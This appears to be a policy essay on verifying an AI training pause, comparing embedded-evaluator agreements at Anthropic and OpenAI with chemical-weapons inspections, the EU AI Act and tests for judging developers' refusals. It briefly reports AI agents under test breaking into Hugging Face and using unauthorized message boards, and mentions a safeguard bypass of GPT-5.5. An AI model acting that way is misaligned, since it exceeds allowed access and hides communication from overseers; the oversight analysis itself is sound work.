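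METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. The third adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the first tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward.

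Extending trust gradually makes sense when a company has chosen its own assessor, but it would work badly for inspectors checking a pause on behalf of a rival. The developer would not know these inspectors, so they would start in the tier where it must approve whatever they publish. A six-week pause could end before they reached a higher tier.

The list of what inspectors may not see is more promising. An inspector can count chips, check cabling and add up chip-hours without knowing the model's architecture. The architecture would matter for rerunning a job, but approved machines could do that without showing it to anyone. Excluding customer data is a bigger problem because an inspector who can't read the traffic has difficulty telling customer work from reinforcement learning.

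### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their tasks are narrower than the September pledge suggested. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of its models' behavior. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

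Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out part of the organization's terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more details of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
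| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data and model versions relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Anything infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Any access beyond the agreed list |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions; limits on using what employees say | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
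| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how limits affected its conclusions | Will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

The last row improves on the 2025 contracts, because readers of Transluce's report will at least know what OpenAI refused. But the rule on internal-only models would defeat an inspection of a training pause. The model whose training has stopped is almost always unreleased, so the inspector could not report publicly on it.

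The terms that thezvi quotes also restrict how Apollo can use conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms could protect a company from careless remarks, but if the company were hiding a training run, the request for confirmation would also warn it that somebody had talked.

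Critics objected mainly that OpenAI's program does not give assessors the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

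OpenAI told NPR, in an article carried by WXPR, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The critics are right about the broken promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Their complaint about the approval of individual staff is weaker, because states can also reject nuclear inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on September 29, 2026, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less access, with the right to say publicly that it had.

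As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most important gap for a pause. OpenAI had announced a pause in training less than two months earlier, and no assessor's published task includes checking that pause.

A dispute over firings has made the restrictions on conversations look worse. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their fear matters for a pause because Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be among the first verification methods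 ready for use.

### Six days at OpenAI

Before these agreements, a developer's control over access had already affected an investigation by two nonprofits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior.

Under the agreed limits described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, July 7 to 13, but said in a later presentation that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and that the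 compromise of its own systems continued after July 13.

A developer could set similar limits on an inspector. It might ask the inspector to confirm that a named cluster was idle between two dates, and the inspector could truthfully do so even if a forbidden run took place on another cluster or finished the week before. An agreement on a pause therefore has to fix the sites and dates before the developer knows what it might want to hide.

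The investigation was supposed to take two days. According to Reuters, it took six, over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Late data and a short visit can thus limit an investigation as much as a refusal would, but nobody has to defend refusing access.

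OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

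This frank admission suggests that a developer can influence a report without making any threat. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they wanted the next company to give them access too. A resident inspector without a legal right of access would probably feel this pressure more strongly.

### Drug companies and chemical companies

Trade-secret objections helped to defeat one arms control agreement, but negotiators accommodated them in another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, opposed routine visits because they could expose confidential business information.

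The companies' concern was serious because a microbe bred to produce a drug can multiply, so a visitor who left with a trace of it might be able to grow as much as a competitor needed. In this respect, a production strain is more like a training recipe than model weights, since the valuable part is small enough to carry out unnoticed. But Britain ran practice inspections at its own plants in the 1990s and concluded that careful limits on access could protect commercial secrets.

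In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance. These objections were linked, because limits on visits that protect companies also make the visits less likely to detect violations. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise end up with inspections that are too weak to reassure a rival but still too intrusive for developers.

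The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a different approach. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right under the treaty to refuse, but it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is managed access. The treaty's Verification Annex lists measures that the state may take:

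- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings or rooms
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places.

Each of these measures has an obvious equivalent in a data center. Staff could cover screens, let the inspector choose racks at random, and answer only whether a job exceeded the agreed limit. A state may give less than full access to protect a secret, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. The inspectors' final report must also assess how much access and cooperation they received.

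The treaty's Confidentiality Annex also binds the inspectorate. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organization grades information by sensitivity. If a member accuses the organization of a breach, a special commission considers the case. However, the annex says the organization is not liable for leaks by its staff. Under such rules, an AI developer could not recover its losses from the organization if an inspector leaked its training recipe.

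The Chemical Weapons Convention has two weaknesses as a model for an AI pause. First, a state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, which is ample time to stop a training run and move its checkpoints. A resident inspector would avoid this delay. Second, although inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a hostile state with something to hide.

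The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate also approved ratification on the condition that samples could not leave the country for analysis. The United States might demand similar limits on data center inspections.

American chemical companies had supported the treaty and helped test inspection methods during the negotiations. They also stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Drug companies had no comparable reason to accept visits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving AI developers such a reason by allowing only those that submit to oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A developer could still object to an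 inspection, but it would risk losing the ability to accumulate those chips.

### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act lets a regulator decide what it needs to see. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Each demand must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

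A developer that fails to give access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer might still prefer paying that to losing a secret it thought gave it a lead of several months over competitors.

Under Article 78, officials and experts must protect the developer's trade secrets and source code, request only data that are strictly necessary, keep them secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. Neither article makes trade secrecy a ground for refusing access. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, protecting intellectual property is a reason to withhold information.

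The Act would still be a poor tool for checking a pause. Its access powers cover models, not the stationing of inspectors in data centers. Most of its duties apply once a developer puts a model on the European market, but a pause concerns models that may never reach that market. An American developer would also see a European official reading its code as a foreign inspector, despite the duty of secrecy in Article 78. The Act's procedure is useful, though, because the regulator gives its reasons before the developer provides access, and those who receive the data must keep it secret.

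### Telling a sound objection from a pretext

A developer can have reasons to withhold information that are unrelated to theft. Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A company in that position would prefer that outsiders not record embarrassing facts, and it can object more respectably by citing trade secrets than by admitting that the facts are embarrassing.

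Suppose an inspector with deep access finds a job on 8,000 chips that is logged only as permitted research. The inspector asks to read the job's code, and the developer refuses on security grounds. Four tests can help judge the refusal.

One test of a security objection is whether the developer names the secret. An objection that cites only "security" could cover everything in the building, but someone can examine the claim that "the third file contains our method for choosing training data." That claim also suggests that the inspector could read the other files. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture passes this test, while the general grounds in Apollo's agreement would need more detail each time OpenAI used them. Naming a secret reveals that it exists, so the developer could give the details only to whoever rules on the dispute.

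Another question is whether a less intrusive check would be enough. The inspector wants to know whether the job is forbidden training, which may not require reading the code. Machines could rerun part of the job, or the developer could cover the sensitive lines and show the rest. Belfield describes an even more limited method, in which an auditor sends random mathematical challenges to chips. Late replies show only that the chips may be busy with something else, so the method would not identify the job, but it could confirm a developer's claim that chips were idle. If a developer rejects every alternative, it is probably worried about what the inspector would find.

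Whether a third party can rule on the objection also matters. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. This is better than letting the team under review decide, but a rival would not regard the committee as neutral because it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

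METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to an outside ruling. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of a report that Anthropic had redacted for the public and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of another report that included five passages missing from the public one. Such reviews at least give readers an assessment from someone who has seen the withheld material. But METR still relies on Anthropic for access, so two rival states would need an arbiter that neither could dismiss.

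The last test is whether anyone records the refusal. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way for evaluators to report the conditions they worked under, including their resources and access. Transluce plans to use a similar published standard. A single refusal may mean nothing, but a record of them could show that the developer always objected to questions about the same racks, or objected more often in the fourth week of a pause. The record should include delays, since a list of refusals would have missed the late transcripts at OpenAI.

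A developer hiding a forbidden training run could pass three of these tests by putting a real trade secret in the run's files. It could name the secret, submit to a ruling and let the inspector record the result. Only the search for a less intrusive check would lead the inspector to examine what the chips were doing, so an agreement should give that test the most weight.

### Whether a refusal should count as failure

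Some developers will still refuse access after a fair ruling. Their refusals should arguably be treated as a failure to verify the pause, because the inspectorate can't know what it isn't allowed to see, and if refusing carries no penalty, every cheater will refuse. A developer that wants its rivals to hold back is asking them to take a risk, so it seems fair for it to bear the burden of proof. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final version after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe.

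Developers have a good argument against treating a refusal as a failed inspection. A rival could ask for something it knew they could never show, such as the weights, and then announce that they had failed. Rivals would be able to use the threat of a bad verdict to extract secrets. Developers with the strongest security would refuse most often and look the most guilty, and that prospect might deter companies from accepting inspectors at all. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which addresses part of this problem, the governing council also considers whether the state that demanded an inspection abused its right to demand one.

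How suspicious a refusal should look depends on how often honest developers refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of developers are cheating, that cheaters refuse a certain request 90 percent of the time, and that honest developers refuse it 30 percent of the time because it touches real secrets. The share of refusals that come from cheaters is then

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14 percent.

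Treating such a refusal as proof of cheating would be unfair. The inspectorate could also offer a less intrusive check. If honest developers refused it only 3 percent of the time, and cheaters still refused it 90 percent of the time because it would expose them, the same calculation would give a 61 percent chance that a developer who refuses is cheating. Better inspection methods therefore protect honest developers' secrets and make it easier to distinguish those developers from cheaters.

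The inspectorate could also report a pause as unverified, rather than kept or broken, and state how much computing the developer's refusal leaves unexplained. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, a hidden run would need about 6,900 chips to reach 10²⁵ operations in six weeks. A refusal that covers two racks of 72 chips could hide at most about 2 percent of such a run, so a rival could reasonably ignore it. The refusal to explain the job on 8,000 chips could hide the whole run, so the inspectorate should not verify the pause until the developer has answered the question in some way.

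About 48 small refusals, covering two racks each, would together hide as much as the large one. An agreement could therefore limit the total that a developer may refuse. For example, the developer might be allowed to keep inspectors away from up to 1,000 chips at a time without giving a reason, which would leave room for about 15 percent of a run of that size. Beyond that allowance, the developer would have to accept another check or an unverified result. This would suit a pause on large pretraining runs, but it would be far too generous for a promise like OpenAI's in September, which also covered tests that a small team could run on a few dozen chips.

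An inspectorate would also need to rule on a disputed refusal within days, while the developer's rivals still had time to respond by ending their own pauses. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, but a six-week pause could begin and end between two such reports.
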